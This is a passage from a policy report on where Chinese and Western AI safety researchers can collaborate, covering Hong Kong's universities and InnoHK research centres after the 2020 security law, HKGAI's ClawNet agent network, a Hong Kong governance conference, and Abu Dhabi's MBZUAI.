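Washington has been less selective about chips. Its November 2026 licensing rule applies to Singapore even though Singapore was a founding signatory of Pax Silica. This is close to what Chong predicted, although the rule also covers other countries.

### Which pressures reach safety researchers

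China's review of foreign investment affects companies with something to sell, but it gives Beijing no obvious power over a list of research priorities or a published test. The chip rule also has little effect on safety exchanges, though it could hinder a large joint laboratory.

Travel restrictions matter much more. Beijing barred the Manus founders from leaving China because of a business deal, but it can use the same kind of ban on a researcher whose knowledge it considers valuable. The people most at risk work on advanced models at Chinese companies, and in 2026 they were also the most important new guests at the exchange. University researchers who study how to evaluate published models are probably safer, because they know less that Beijing would want to keep in the country.

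The contest between Pax Silica and WAICO could also affect who attends, and the effect may be larger on the Chinese side. No American official was listed among the contributors in 2026, so Washington would have little official support to withdraw if Singapore joined WAICO, though it could still discourage American companies from sending staff. Beijing could hold back more people, including the contributors from Shanghai AI Lab and CAICT. If Singapore declined WAICO's invitation and this offended Beijing, Chinese officials could keep those contributors at home without announcing any restriction on Singapore.

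## Hong Kong's universities as a research bridge before and after 2020

Hong Kong's universities can employ Chinese and Western researchers in the same department for years, while Singapore's exchanges bring them together for a day or two. The city has eight publicly funded universities with about 5,400 academics. For two decades after Britain returned Hong Kong to China in 1997, foreign scholars could work there, close to the mainland but not under its rules. In 2020 Beijing imposed a security law on the city, and Washington stopped treating it as separate from China.

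### How the bridge worked

Western academics found much in Hong Kong that they already knew. Universities taught in English and recruited staff from abroad, and the courts followed the common law. The Basic Law, which serves as the city's constitution, guaranteed academic freedom. Foreign academics helped to review applications to the Research Grants Council, a public body that funds university research. The internet was open too. Google Scholar, a search engine for research papers, works in Hong Kong but not on the mainland, as Lem (2023) notes in *Can Hong Kong remain a global higher education hub?*

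American law also helped, because under a 1992 act the United States treated Hong Kong separately from China for purposes such as visas and technology exports. The city had its own customs service and export controls, and American firms could send powerful computers there on easier terms than to Shanghai.

The universities' links to the mainland depended on students, grants and shared campuses. Mainland graduates came to Hong Kong for doctorates, and some Hong Kong scientists applied for mainland grants with colleagues there. One scientist told Lem that the mainland grants were larger and less competitive, and that no senior administrator had pushed her to apply.

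The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) went further, opening a second campus in Guangzhou, in southern China, in September 2022. According to Ithaka S+R's *Crossing Boundaries*, the two campuses are legally and financially separate but planned to merge the rest of their teaching and research by 2025. Staff and students at either campus would have full use of both. A doctoral student in Guangzhou could then work closely with a Hong Kong professor who publishes with researchers in California. Those researchers would have to find out whether the data was in Hong Kong or mainland China, and Ithaka S+R identifies AI and data sharing as areas where this could trouble foreign partners.

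### What changed between 2020 and 2024

Beijing imposed the National Security Law on 30 June 2020, after a year of mass protests in which students were prominent. The law created the offences of secession, subversion, terrorism and collusion with foreign forces, each with a maximum sentence of life in prison. Its terms apply to people anywhere in the world.

The US government reacted within weeks. Trump's *Executive Order on Hong Kong Normalization* (2020), issued on 14 July, declared that the city was no longer autonomous enough to justify separate treatment. On 23 December, the government removed Hong Kong from the list of destinations in its export rules and put it under the entry for China. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Removal of Hong Kong as a Separate Destination* (2020), American officials could no longer distinguish between sending controlled goods to Hong Kong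 and to the mainland. The rule also acknowledges that Hong Kong still runs its own customs and export controls.

The July order directed officials to take steps to "terminate" future exchanges with China and Hong Kong under Fulbright, the US government's main academic exchange programme. The State Department then told American scholars that the 2020–21 exchange "will not operate" (South China Morning Post, *Washington confirms suspension of Fulbright programme for Hong Kong, mainland*). AI researchers lost little directly, because the ten Hong Kong scholars the programme sent to the United States in its last full year were all in the arts, humanities and social sciences (The Standard, *HK China Fulbright scholarships end under Trump executive order*).

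Other parts of the order affected scientists more. The order suspended earth science cooperation between the US Geological Survey and an institute at the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK). It also ended visa advantages for people from Hong Kong. People born there now wait in the queue for China for American permanent residency, and several kinds of work visa expire sooner. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *POTUS issues Executive Order on Hong Kong, affecting visas* lists these changes as fully in effect.

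In March 2024 Hong Kong's legislature passed its own security law, the Safeguarding National Security Ordinance, which added new offences and gave the police more power. Its definition of state secrets can include scientific and technological secrets if disclosing them would be likely to endanger national security, and AI researchers are far more likely to encounter such secrets than to advocate secession.

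### Who left and who came

Academic departures rose after 2020. The South China Morning Post reported that the universities lost 277 academics in 2020–21 and 362 in 2021–22. Its article *Academic staff departures at Hong Kong public universities hit highest since 1997* put the 2022–23 figure at 380, or 7.6 per cent of the total, the highest since 1997. The figure was 378 in 2023–24. The Hong Kong government's *Academic staff members of universities funded by University Grants Committee* puts the 2021–22 figure at 399, so departures may have peaked that year rather than in 2022–23.

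These figures include people who retired or whose contracts ended, so they do not measure political flight. Some of those who left may also have delayed moving during the Covid-19 pandemic. In 2022–23, the year of the reported record, 615 people joined the universities, about 1.6 times as many as left (The Standard). Between 2021–22 and 2023–24 the number of academics grew by 8.5 per cent, to 5,398.

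The mix of staff has changed more than the number of staff. In 2023–24, 30.8 per cent of academics came from outside both Hong Kong and the mainland, and a slightly smaller share were local, according to the South China Morning Post (2024). That leaves nearly 40 per cent from the mainland, the largest group.

Many of the new professors took their doctorates in the United States and worked there for years, so a mainland birthplace is a poor guide to where they trained or whom they know. For AI safety, someone who can call former colleagues in both Berkeley and Beijing may be a better link than a British or American professor who knows nobody on the mainland. But American officials may look harder at that person's contacts because they span both countries.

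Hong Kong has tried to benefit from the trouble at American universities. In April 2025 its education secretary, Christine Choi, said that renowned professors were moving from American institutions because of visa policy and geopolitical tension, but she declined to give details. The next month, after the US government moved to stop Harvard from enrolling foreign students, HKUST promised Harvard's students unconditional offers. The Straits Times reported that HKUST had hired more than 100 scholars since October 2022 and CUHK more than 150 since 2023.

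Both recruitment drives began well before the American cuts, so the totals cannot show how much the cuts helped. The Straits Times names four prominent arrivals, of whom only the meteorologist Chen Fei had been working in the United States. Gao Yang, who works on space robotics, and the economist Jin Keyu came from London. The mathematician Wei Juncheng came from Canada, where he said grant applications had become more political for scholars born in mainland China. Hong Kong seems to attract Chinese-born scientists who feel less welcome in the West. That is good for its universities, but scientists who left partly because of suspicion may have weaker ties to Western institutions afterwards.

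The change is clearer among students. In 2024–25, 87 per cent of research students on publicly funded programmes came from outside Hong Kong, and 92 per cent of those came from the mainland, according to *Can Hong Kong's internationalisation push attract non-Chinese students?* (Mosheim, 2026). Mainlanders thus made up about four in five of these research students, up from roughly seven in ten a decade earlier. Doctoral students do much of the work in a typical AI laboratory, so a Western professor who collaborates with a Hong Kong laboratory will mostly work with young mainland researchers. This is an advantage if the purpose is to meet them.

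Fewer Westerners travel in the other direction. The universities received 4,876 exchange students in 2022–23, down from more than 7,500 before the pandemic (The Standard's *Number of students quitting unis decline*). Very few students in the degree programmes come from Europe or North America. Laurie Pearcey, who handled external engagement at CUHK, told Lem that the city was more likely to fill a large airliner with students from Astana or Karachi than a small one with students from San Francisco or Sydney. A campus can therefore become more international while doing less to connect China with the West.

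### Papers and partnerships

Joint papers ought to be the best measure of a research bridge, but the usual figures are too general. The Times Higher Education rankings for 2024 placed two Hong Kong universities among the world's top ten for international outlook. That score combines foreign students, foreign staff and papers with foreign co-authors. It counts mainland students and staff as international, so a university could score well while its contacts in America shrank. Bucknall and colleagues found that Chinese and American safety researchers also write papers together directly. Judging Hong Kong's contribution would require counting its AI papers with American co-authors, those with mainland co-authors and, above all, those with both.

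University partnerships seem to have survived better than government ones. Fulbright and the earth-science project ended by presidential order, but Human Rights Watch's *We Can't Write the Truth Anymore* (2024) found that Hong Kong universities still had numerous joint degrees, research programmes and exchanges with leading universities, most of them in democracies. When HKUST opened its Guangzhou campus, partner universities in the United States, Canada and Europe publicly welcomed it. This evidence is encouraging but not conclusive, because an agreement can remain in force after the work under it has dwindled.

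The pressure on American partners is growing. The US Defense Department may not fund research at any institution that works with the Chinese universities on its 1286 list. In October 2026 John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House of Representatives' committee on China, asked the department to add 58 schools and 62 laboratories to the list, according to AsiaOne's *Lawmaker calls for US research funding curbs on more Chinese schools* (2026). Several of these institutions specialise in AI, semiconductors or quantum computing. China's commerce ministry replied that the United States was forcing research institutions to take sides (The Standard's *China says US should stop discriminatory measures against Chinese research institutions* (2026)). If the department listed a Hong Kong university, an American partner with defence grants would probably drop it quickly.

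Universities may pull back before that happens. In August, 30 American universities, including Harvard and MIT, were ordered to audit their research ties with China, and a higher-education group complained that the Pentagon had implied wrongdoing without showing evidence (The Star's *Harvard, MIT among 30 US universities ordered to audit China research ties* (2026)). Administrators who have to compile these audits have an incentive to approve fewer new projects in Hong Kong, even where the rules allow them.

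Congress has also begun to count Hong Kong's money as Chinese. 盧 (2026), in *美國會：中國向美大學提供1860億 意圖轉移研究成果與學術人才*, reports that Moolenaar's committee added $1.9 billion from Hong Kong to more than $4 billion from the mainland, which made China the second-largest foreign source of funding for American universities instead of the fourth. The committee said the money was meant to move research results, influence and talent to China. But the figures include donations as well as contracts, and presumably cover personal gifts from Hong Kong alumni to their old colleges.

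Organisations that pay for exchanges get particular attention. In a November 2025 letter, Moolenaar urged Columbia University to end its association with the China–United States Exchange Foundation, according to the House Select Committee on China. The foundation's founder, Tung Chee-hwa, was Hong Kong's first leader after 1997 and a vice-chairman of a Chinese government advisory body from 2005 to 2023. The foundation was co-sponsoring a student trip to China, the law firm Steptoe reports. Anyone seeking a Hong Kong foundation's money for visits by American AI researchers can expect a similar letter.

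### The dispute over academic freedom

Human Rights Watch interviewed 25 academics and eight students from all eight universities between 2022 and 2024. Most said they regularly censored themselves on Hong Kong and Chinese politics when they taught, wrote, applied for grants or chose conference speakers. A few described direct censorship, including four who said administrators or academic publishers had censored their articles. The group is small, and people with a grievance may have been more willing to talk. But one academic withdrew her interview days later, and such fear would also keep some of the worst cases out of the report.

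Choi disputes this account. Liu reports in The Standard that Choi calls foreign reports about academic freedom "fundamentally misleading" and points out that five Hong Kong universities rank in the world's top 100. She also argues that the security law brought stability, and with it more researchers and more international collaboration.

Her evidence does not refute the complaint. Rankings depend largely on research output and reputation, so a university can rank well for its engineering papers while its historians avoid the Tiananmen massacre of 1989. The growth in staff suggests that academics in general are not fleeing, but Human Rights Watch did not claim they were. It found that the pressure varied with a person's subject, nationality and seniority, and that some physical scientists and foreign passport holders felt little or none.

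The government has gained more control at the top of the universities than inside departments. The city's chief executive, whom Beijing appoints, is chancellor of all eight and chooses many members of their governing councils. In 2023 legislators reduced the share of insiders on CUHK's council. Members of China's national legislature began chairing the Research Grants Council and its parent committee in 2021 and 2022. But Hong Kong has not copied the mainland system, in which Communist Party secretaries work inside each faculty. Professors still largely decide whom to admit, what to teach and which research to pursue. The security law has mostly worked by punishing individuals and making others cautious.

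Immigration officers can also remove people whom a department wants to keep. Rowena He, a historian of the Tiananmen protests at CUHK, lost her post after the authorities refused to extend her visa in 2023. Mendoza (2023), in *How Hong Kong’s national security law is eroding academic rights*, cites a prediction by the lawyer Kevin Yam that such refusals could lead Western governments to see academics from Hong Kong as security risks. Three years later, Washington does treat the city's universities with more suspicion, though mainly because of technology and money. At least four of them, for example, have worked on remote-sensing satellites, which armed forces also use for reconnaissance, according to Radio Free Asia's *What’s Hong Kong’s role in China’s hi-tech military plans?* (2024)

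### Huang's gateway argument

Hong Kong's universities used to be better than mainland China's, but Times Higher Education now ranks Peking and Tsinghua 12th and 13th in the world and the University of Hong Kong 33rd. In *Hong Kong is China's global science gateway*, Huang (2026), who studies higher education at Hiroshima University, argues that the city is still valuable because scientific leadership depends on connections as well as on money and laboratories. Huang thinks Hong Kong's universities are too few to handle China's contacts with the world, but that by staying open they can reassure foreign partners that working with Chinese institutions is less risky than they fear.

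For this to succeed, foreigners have to see Hong Kong as part of the Chinese system, or its good conduct won't count as evidence about the rest of that system. They also have to see it as different, with independent universities and no political limits on collaboration. Closer integration with the mainland strengthens the Chinese connection and helps link Hong Kong's research with mainland industry, but it weakens the difference that made foreigners trust the city. Huang adds that the perception of lost autonomy can damage that trust even if universities keep their autonomy in practice. Partners who feel unsure will go elsewhere, perhaps to Singapore, and will be hard to win back.

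The staff and student figures fit the integration part of Huang's argument, as does the Guangzhou campus, which goes beyond a partnership between two universities. There is less sign that foreign partners are leaving, since departures have levelled off, recruitment is strong and the joint degrees continue. Huang offers no data of his own and does not say how much integration would be too much, so a critic could reasonably reply that Hong Kong has already integrated a great deal without losing its partners.

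His idea that Hong Kong reassures foreigners about China holds up less well, at least with the US government. Since 2020 Washington has concluded that China's control makes Hong Kong riskier, and has changed its export rules accordingly. Individual professors may still judge the city by their own experience, but their universities have to follow those rules.

Huang also concedes that openness may not overcome security concerns in a few sensitive fields. AI is plainly one of them, so his argument is more convincing for a joint project on air pollution than for one on dangerous capabilities in frontier models.

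Beijing seems to understand the value of the difference. Joshua Mok, then a vice-president of Lingnan University in Hong Kong, told Lem that mainland officials had encouraged the city's university presidents to make their institutions more international.

Hong Kong's government has also raised its cap on non-local students, from 20 to 40 per cent in 2024–25 and to 50 per cent from 2026–27. William Lo of Durham University told Times Higher Education that the latest rise was clearly aimed at mainland students, which would make the campuses more integrated but not more Western.

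### Where technical AI safety work fits

Hong Kong researchers who test AI models generally have more to fear from American export law than from the local authorities. Historians there face considerable risk from the authorities and almost none from export law. One Hong Kong scientist told Lem that she and her colleagues were "insulated from political issues", and a paper on making a model more reliable seems unlikely to offend the security police. But researchers who test AI models depend on American chips, models and co-authors, all of which Washington can restrict.

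The insulation is only partial. Even tests for biased or false answers in several languages, which look easy for rivals to share, can be politically sensitive, because a thorough test of a Chinese model would include questions about Tiananmen or Taiwan. A Hong Kong team might leave those questions out, and a Western co-author would then have to decide whether to publish an incomplete test. Research on AI law and policy is more exposed to political pressure because it may involve criticising the Chinese government's choices.

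Foreign funding could also be a political risk. Human Rights Watch describes a project at a leading Hong Kong university that became independent after a senior manager worried about its foreign funders and called it "anti-China". The project left the city after the security law took effect. Western philanthropists pay for much of the world's AI safety research, so a Hong Kong group would be wise to ask its university about a grant before accepting it. Local public money is politically safer, and the government funds research centres that bring in overseas partners.

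Some Hong Kong groups already do AI safety research with Western colleagues. At HKUST, Yangqiu Song's group studied how users could get ChatGPT to reveal personal information, with co-authors at Peking University and the University of Illinois. Bo Han's group at Hong Kong Baptist University worked with Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the University of Sydney on jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's safeguards. Both projects brought together mainland and Western researchers in 2023, three years after the security law. At the University of Hong Kong, the philosopher Simon Goldstein has written with Peter Salib, a law professor in Houston, about whether giving AI systems certain legal rights would make humans safer.

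None of these projects needed a Western researcher to move to Hong Kong. Co-authors can work on published models from their own offices, which avoids most of the visa and export problems. A postdoc who takes a job in the city gets to know mainland students much better, but has to consider how the job will look when applying later for an American defence grant. An academic at CUHK told Lem in 2023 that he would not give up a tenured job elsewhere to come, because nobody could say what Hong Kong would be like in five years.

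## How Hong Kong's government research centres bring in overseas partners

The Hong Kong government's InnoHK programme funds research centres run jointly by local and non-local institutions. This lets overseas academics work with Hong Kong researchers without giving up a tenured job to move there. The centres offer laboratory space, salaries and several years of public money, while Singapore's exchanges offer none of these. In return, the Hong Kong government wants products and companies as well as papers.

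### How InnoHK pays for a centre

In July 2018 the finance committee of Hong Kong's legislature approved HK$10 billion (about US$1.3 billion) for two groups of centres, one in healthcare and one in AI and robotics (Hong Kong Legislative Council, 2019). *Proposals to Strengthen the Research and Technological Capabilities of Hong Kong* (Hong Kong Legislative Council, 2018), from two months earlier, divides the sum into HK$8 billion for ten years of running costs, HK$800 million to set up 20 centres and HK$1.2 billion for later equipment and refurbishment. Officials argued that without this funding a university would find it very expensive to open an outpost far from its home campus.

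The Innovation and Technology Commission's *Guidance Notes for Submitting New Proposals for SEAM@InnoHK* (2025) set the rules for a third group of centres. A university or research institution applies as the "parent institute" and then manages the centre. The parent and its main partners should be among the best in the world, for instance in the top 100 of a subject ranking. Each non-local university must send a letter of support signed by a vice-president or someone more senior. Professors therefore cannot join on their own, and a university that is wary of taking part can easily refuse by not signing.

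Each centre is a company limited by guarantee under Hong Kong law, a form common among charities. Its board must include a senior representative of the parent, someone from the parent's technology transfer office and at least two outsiders. The parent supplies the chair. An overseas university has no guaranteed seat unless it is a parent.

The local university usually supplies the management, and the overseas partner contributes expertise and people. Hong Kong pays for most of the rest, including up to HK$53,000 a month for a postdoc and up to HK$3 million a year in housing for a centre's non-local staff. Up to half of a project's research spending can take place outside the centre if the government agrees in writing beforehand. This may matter more to a Western academic than the salary, because much of the work can stay in their home laboratory.

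The 2018 plan left ownership of results to a separate agreement for each centre. The signatories would be the Innovation and Technology Commission, the centre's parent, and the public corporation that runs the Hong Kong Science Park, where the centres are based. An overseas collaborator that is not a parent would presumably need its own contract to secure any rights. Terms can differ between centres, so a partner should settle them before it sends anyone.

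Funding normally lasts four or five years, and centres must submit plans, reports and audited accounts each year. The government expects them to support themselves in the long run. It counts their patents, licences and start-ups as well as their papers and doctoral students, so a centre that publishes well but sells nothing may have a weak case for more funding. The early centres are now reaching the point where they would need to make that case. In September 2026 Cordelia Chung, who chairs the Science Park corporation, described InnoHK as starting its second five-year period (HKSTP, 2026).

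### Which partners take part

The Innovation and Technology Commission's *Research Centres/Laboratories Admitted to InnoHK Research Clusters* lists 12 centres for AI and robotics. Seven have an American partner, including a perceptual intelligence centre that the Chinese University of Hong Kong runs with MIT and two robotics centres that work with Berkeley. Five centres have a partner from Britain, two from Switzerland, two from mainland China, and one each from Germany, Singapore and South Africa. Some centres have partners from several countries.

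Only one of the 12, the Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics, combines Western and mainland partners. It belongs to the Hong Kong branch of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, China's main state research organisation, and works with King's College London and the academy's Institute of Automation. One of its projects is a language model for medical diagnosis and surgery. At most of the other centres, a Western engineer would meet mainland researchers as staff or students of a Hong Kong university, not as representatives of a mainland institution.

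The pattern is quite different in the third group, which covers energy, materials, manufacturing and sustainable development. The table combines the Commission's list with InnoHK's published list for the new centres, whose partners may still change. "Western" here means European, North American or Australian.

| Group | Centres | With an American partner | With both Western and mainland partners |
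|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 14 | 5 | 2 |
| AI and robotics | 12 | 7 | 1 |
| Energy, materials, manufacturing and sustainable development | 8 | 0 | 7 |

Mixed centres have become normal, but they have no American partners. Politics may not be the only reason, since the research subjects also differ. But applications for the third group closed in August 2025, five years after Washington stopped treating Hong Kong separately from China. An American university vice-president asked to sign a letter that year had good reasons to decline, while European universities seem to have worried less. If the pattern holds, InnoHK will connect mainland China mainly with Europe, which is less useful for AI safety because the leading Western developers are American.

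#### Partners that have gone from the list

Stanford is the clearest case of a Western partner whose role has changed. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology announced that it had set up the AI Chip Center for Emerging Smart Systems with Stanford and two local universities, with HK$443.9 million from InnoHK. The South China Morning Post also named the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign as a partner. The Commission's current list includes neither Stanford nor Illinois. It includes two Swiss institutions and another American university, Notre Dame. However, the Science Park's directory entry, HKSTP's *AI Chip Center for Emerging Smart Systems Limited*, still lists Stanford.

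American chip restrictions may be the reason, but there is no public explanation to confirm this. The centre could still attract an American partner, Notre Dame. Stanford remains a partner in a Hong Kong centre for brain diseases, so at most it has withdrawn from the more sensitive subject.

Four other centres are no longer on the list. Officials still speak of 16 AI and robotics laboratories, but the current list has 12, so they are probably counting every centre that InnoHK ever admitted, including these four. One of the four is the Centre for Advances in Reliability and Safety, whose main research collaborator was the University of Maryland, according to the Hong Kong Polytechnic University (PolyU). The four may have reached the end of their first funding period and not won a second.

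A centre can leave the list without closing. A centre for industrial AI that began with a German partner, RWTH Aachen Campus, is also missing from the list, but Xinhua's *Hong Kong sets up facility to promote industrial use of embodied AI* (2026) reports that it opened a facility for training humanoid robots in October 2026. The centre now operates under the Hong Kong Productivity Council, a public body that helps local industry.

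### Cambridge and Tsinghua in one centre

The Center for Advanced and Smart Manufacturing illustrates what the newer arrangement offers. The government approved it and seven other centres in March 2026 and promised the eight about HK$2.5 billion in total (InnoHK, 2026), an average of roughly HK$310 million each. Its parent institutions are City University of Hong Kong and Cambridge, and its collaborators are Oxford, Tsinghua and the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne.

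Suppose engineers from Cambridge and Tsinghua have a research budget of HK$20 million to build an AI system that spots faults on a production line. With the Hong Kong government's approval, they could spend up to HK$10 million of it in Cambridge and Beijing, and the rest at the Science Park. A Tsinghua postdoc and a Cambridge postdoc could work there together for several years on Hong Kong salaries, and neither would need a grant from the other's government.

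However, the arrangement creates legal complications. British export rules apply to the Cambridge team, and American rules also apply if it brings controlled American software. InnoHK's emphasis on patents and licences is also hard to reconcile with the American exemption for fundamental research, which the project could lose if it agreed to keep results confidential for a future product.

Hong Kong can also stop the funding at once if it finds that a parent or the centre has acted against the interest of national security, or reasonably believes that one of them is about to. Cambridge is a parent, so the condition covers its conduct too. It is unclear how broadly officials would read this, but if they read it broadly, events in a different Cambridge department, which the engineers do not control, could put the money at risk.

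Partners may also have to answer for other parts of InnoHK. InnoHK says the main project of its space robotics centre is rover and energy technology for China's national aerospace mission. The manufacturing centre is a separate company with separate partners, but an American official looking for reasons to cut Cambridge's defence grants may give that separation little weight.

In principle, a similar centre for AI safety could pay a Tsinghua researcher and a Berkeley researcher to test open-weight models together for five years. Justifying it in the application would be harder, because the 2025 rules require at least ten pages on commercial use and social impact for every research programme and exclude proposals without a realistic plan to put the results into use. Published tests for dangerous behaviour could greatly benefit society but have few obvious buyers. Applicants would do best to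 promise something narrower, such as a testing service for banks or hospitals, and include the riskier subjects alongside it.

### HKGAI

The InnoHK centre closest to frontier AI is the Hong Kong Generative AI Research and Development Center (HKGAI), founded in 2023. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology leads it with four other local universities. Its only non-local partner is the National University of Singapore, so it has no formal tie to an American or mainland institution.

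HKGAI mostly builds products for Hong Kong. In 2025 it launched HKGAI V1, which it calls the city's first locally developed large language model, and in November that year it released a chatbot called HKChat. By March 2026 HKChat had more than 720,000 registered users, according to The Star's *HKGAI to launch world’s first governed AI agent network amid OpenClaw frenzy*, though the figure doesn't show how many used it regularly. Planned features included help with choosing a school and analysis of horse races. Nearly 50,000 civil servants had taken part in trials of the centre's tools for writing documents and recording meetings.

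These products have a sensible purpose. The meeting tool can transcribe people who mix three languages, as many in Hong Kong do, and a foreign company might not bother to get that right. But a Western safety researcher would share few of the problems that these products address.

ClawNet, a network in which AI agents work with people and with each other, is the exception. HKGAI announced it in March 2026, when Chinese regulators were worried about the agent OpenClaw. Each agent in ClawNet has a "social identity" that records whose agent it is and what it may do. People authorise the decisions, the agent acts within those limits, and the network records every action. Zhang Yonggang, a researcher on the project, argued that nobody can define the limits of an agent's authority without such an identity.

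That argument is correct but incomplete. A hospital has to know who sent an agent that asks for a patient's records, but an identity alone does not stop the agent from exceeding its authority. The software around the agent has to block the forbidden action, even when an attacker has tricked the agent into trying it. In April the centre invited visitors at a trade fair to try security tests on ClawNet, according to HKUST's *Hong Kong Generative AI Research and Development Center Showcases AI Application Achievements* (2026). The university claimed that ClawNet reduced the risk of data leaks but gave no results.

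ClawNet's design overlaps with the principles for agents that Singapore's second exchange produced two months later, especially on least privilege, traceable identity and auditability. HKGAI planned to publish the code, which would let researchers in Beijing and Berkeley test attacks on ClawNet from their own offices and compare results.

### The AI Research and Development Institute

The government is also setting up the Hong Kong Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Institute, which it wholly owns. Legislators approved HK$1 billion for the institute in September 2025. Harry Shum, a former Microsoft executive, chairs the 14-member board that the government appointed in March 2026, according to the Innovation, Technology and Industry Bureau's *Government announces appointments to Board of Directors* (2026). Guo Yike, who directs HKGAI, is also a member.

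Official accounts of the institute's role in safety differ. Ashraf (2026) reports in *Lam* that the justice secretary, Paul Lam, promised in June that the institute would set AI standards and work with other regions on the safe use of AI. The board's terms of reference, in the Digital Policy Office's *Hong Kong Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Institute*, are mainly about research, talent, industry and international collaboration. They mention risk management and cybersecurity only in relation to the institute's own operations. The institute will also advise the government on AI governance, so it could still develop a standards programme, but the board's instructions to help industry are much clearer.

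It is also unclear whether the institute has opened. Officials said it would start work in the second half of 2026. In July the Hong Kong Government was still promising that it would start soon, and in September the city's new five-year plan described its work in the future tense, according to The Standard's *First Five-Year Plan*. It may have started quietly since then. For now, a foreign safety institute that wants a government counterpart in Hong Kong can write to the board, but there is no published programme for it to join.

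### How much of the work is safety research

Since October 2024, the Hong Kong government has subsidised the use of a supercomputing centre at Cyberport, a state-owned technology park. An annex to the Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Work on Promoting Artificial Intelligence Ecosystem Development* (2026) lists 31 projects that had signed agreements by the end of May.

Judging by their titles, two of the 31 projects are partly about making AI itself safer or more reliable. One, at the University of Hong Kong, aims to build a medical model whose reasoning doctors can interpret and rely on. The other, at the Polytechnic University, includes "safe, trustworthy, and ethical" AI for geography and climate. Three more use AI for security: two police projects, on deepfakes and cyber threats, and a company's tool for defending networks. The other 26 develop models or apply them to subjects such as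 drug discovery, office work and government procurement. One of these, a banking regulator's testing scheme for generative AI, may also include some safety work.

No title mentions dangerous abilities, loss of control or the testing of frontier models. This count probably misses some safety research, because titles are an imperfect guide and such research often needs too little computing to require a subsidy. But HKGAI's display at the April trade fair had a similar balance. ClawNet was the only safety project among seven applications, which also included a legal assistant and a program that turns humming into songs.

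Hong Kong's safety researchers include university groups that study jailbreaks and privacy with Western colleagues. They seem to have found these colleagues through their own contacts rather than through the government's large programmes, which have funded work on robots, medicine and local services.

### The University of Hong Kong's conference

The University of Hong Kong has done more to bring Chinese and Western people together to discuss AI governance. Its conference on 10 and 11 April 2026 had 38 speakers and over 400 registrations, according to the university's *HKU Hosts Hong Kong Global AI Governance Conference 2026* (2026). The organisers belong to a data science institute with a private benefactor, Leong Ka Chai, so the event did not depend on InnoHK.

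The programme in the University of Hong Kong's *Hong Kong Global AI Governance Conference 2026* (2026) lists 34 speakers and moderators. Eleven worked in Hong Kong, and seven came from companies and institutions that the university lists under China, including Tsinghua, Alibaba's research institute and the AI company SenseTime. Five came from American universities, four of them from Harvard. One of the four, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, took part by video. The rest came mainly from Britain, Singapore and other parts of Asia.

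The Americans were mostly scholars of law and ethics, and the programme lists nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Three or four sessions were about education. One session covered US-China technology relations, with Mark Wu of Harvard and Xue Lan of Tsinghua, who also helped plan both Singapore exchanges. Speakers in that session suggested Hong Kong as a place for such conversations because it stands between two legal and intellectual traditions.

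The conference's panels discussed standards, reporting requirements and government purchasing rules as ways to enforce cooperation, but they did not recommend a particular version, and the conference adopted no proposals. The most definite advice came from Glenn Cohen, also of Harvard, in the closing speech. He argued that each sector needs its own rules, and that hospitals should trust an AI system because of evidence that it works, not only because somebody can explain its answers.

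A smaller meeting on 12 April, the Victoria Harbour Roundtable, was more like the exchanges in Singapore. Officials, academics and company representatives met privately for this Track 1.5 dialogue. Its three themes were AI safety, alignment and regulation across borders; Hong Kong's role as a centre for AI governance; and what universities could do to help. The University of Hong Kong's *Hong Kong Global AI Governance Hub* says the participants produced recommendations, but it does not list the recommendations or name the participants. Privacy may have let them speak more freely, but researchers who were not invited have nothing to build on, whereas anyone can download the Singapore Consensus.

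## Abu Dhabi's AI university between Chinese and American partners

The government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) founded Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in its capital, Abu Dhabi, and recruited professors and students from around the world. Hong Kong's research centres, by contrast, mostly draw on existing universities. MBZUAI can give Chinese and American researchers long-term jobs in the same department, outside both countries' research systems. Hong Kong can also employ researchers from both countries together, but only under Chinese sovereignty.

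### A university built with state money

The UAE government set up MBZUAI by decree in 2019, at first for graduate students only. The university named Eric Xing president the following year (MBZUAI, 2020), shortly before its first students started. Xing, a Chinese-American machine learning researcher, studied at Tsinghua and took his doctorates in the United States. In 2024 he was also still a professor at Carnegie Mellon University.

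The university began with seven professors and 78 students (Xing, *President's message*). By August 2026 it had 140 professors and more than 900 students (MBZUAI, 2026), and it eventually aims to have 400 and 3,000. The number of professors slightly overstates the university's size. Of the 24 who joined between January and August, 11 are visiting, adjunct or affiliated staff, most of whom keep a post elsewhere (MBZUAI, 2026, list of appointments).

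Money is a large part of the attraction. Senior staff get unrestricted financial support, according to Sifted's *How the 'Stanford of the Middle East' is attracting top European researchers* (2025). Masa Rick, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, writes in *Silicon Oasis* (about early 2025) that students pay no tuition and receive a living allowance. Staff and students also get the right to live in the country. Masa Rick quotes a Chinese source who counted some 800 Nvidia chips at the university, half of them A100s. That would be far too few to train a frontier model today, but plenty to test one with published weights.

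MBZUAI also has laboratories in Paris and Silicon Valley, according to WAM's *MBZUAI marks fifth anniversary with AI milestones* (2026). Only the Abu Dhabi campus works as an intermediary venue. The Silicon Valley laboratory suits Americans who don't want to move, but a Chinese colleague still needs an American visa to work there.

### Where the staff and students come from

Masa Rick found that 25 of the 77 professors in the university's directory came from mainland China and three from Taiwan. Thirteen of the 25 earned their doctorates in the United States, and most of the others earned theirs in Europe, Australia, Singapore, Saudi Arabia or Hong Kong. Only one studied for a doctorate entirely on the mainland. As in Hong Kong, the people who connect the two research systems are mostly Chinese scientists who trained abroad.

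The 2026 appointments lean further towards the West. At least nine of the 24 came from an American institution or still work at one. Only one, the statistician Ajay Jasra, came directly from the mainland, where he taught at the Shenzhen campus of the Chinese University of Hong Kong.

The evidence on students is weaker. An admissions officer told Masa Rick that about 30 per cent of students came from mainland China. MBZUAI has since said that Emiratis are the largest nationality in the class that arrived in August 2026. The two statements are compatible, because that class included about 140 undergraduates, and the university did not teach undergraduates until 2025. The new graduate students include people with degrees from Tsinghua and Harvard, but the university does not say how many came from each.

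The trustees have ties to both China and the United States too. Their chairman, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, is the UAE president's special envoy to China and a trustee of New York University. By early 2025 the board included Lisa Su, who runs the American chip company AMD, and Daniela Rus of MIT, while the Beijing-based investor Kai-Fu Lee had left.

### Joint papers and the dispute over them

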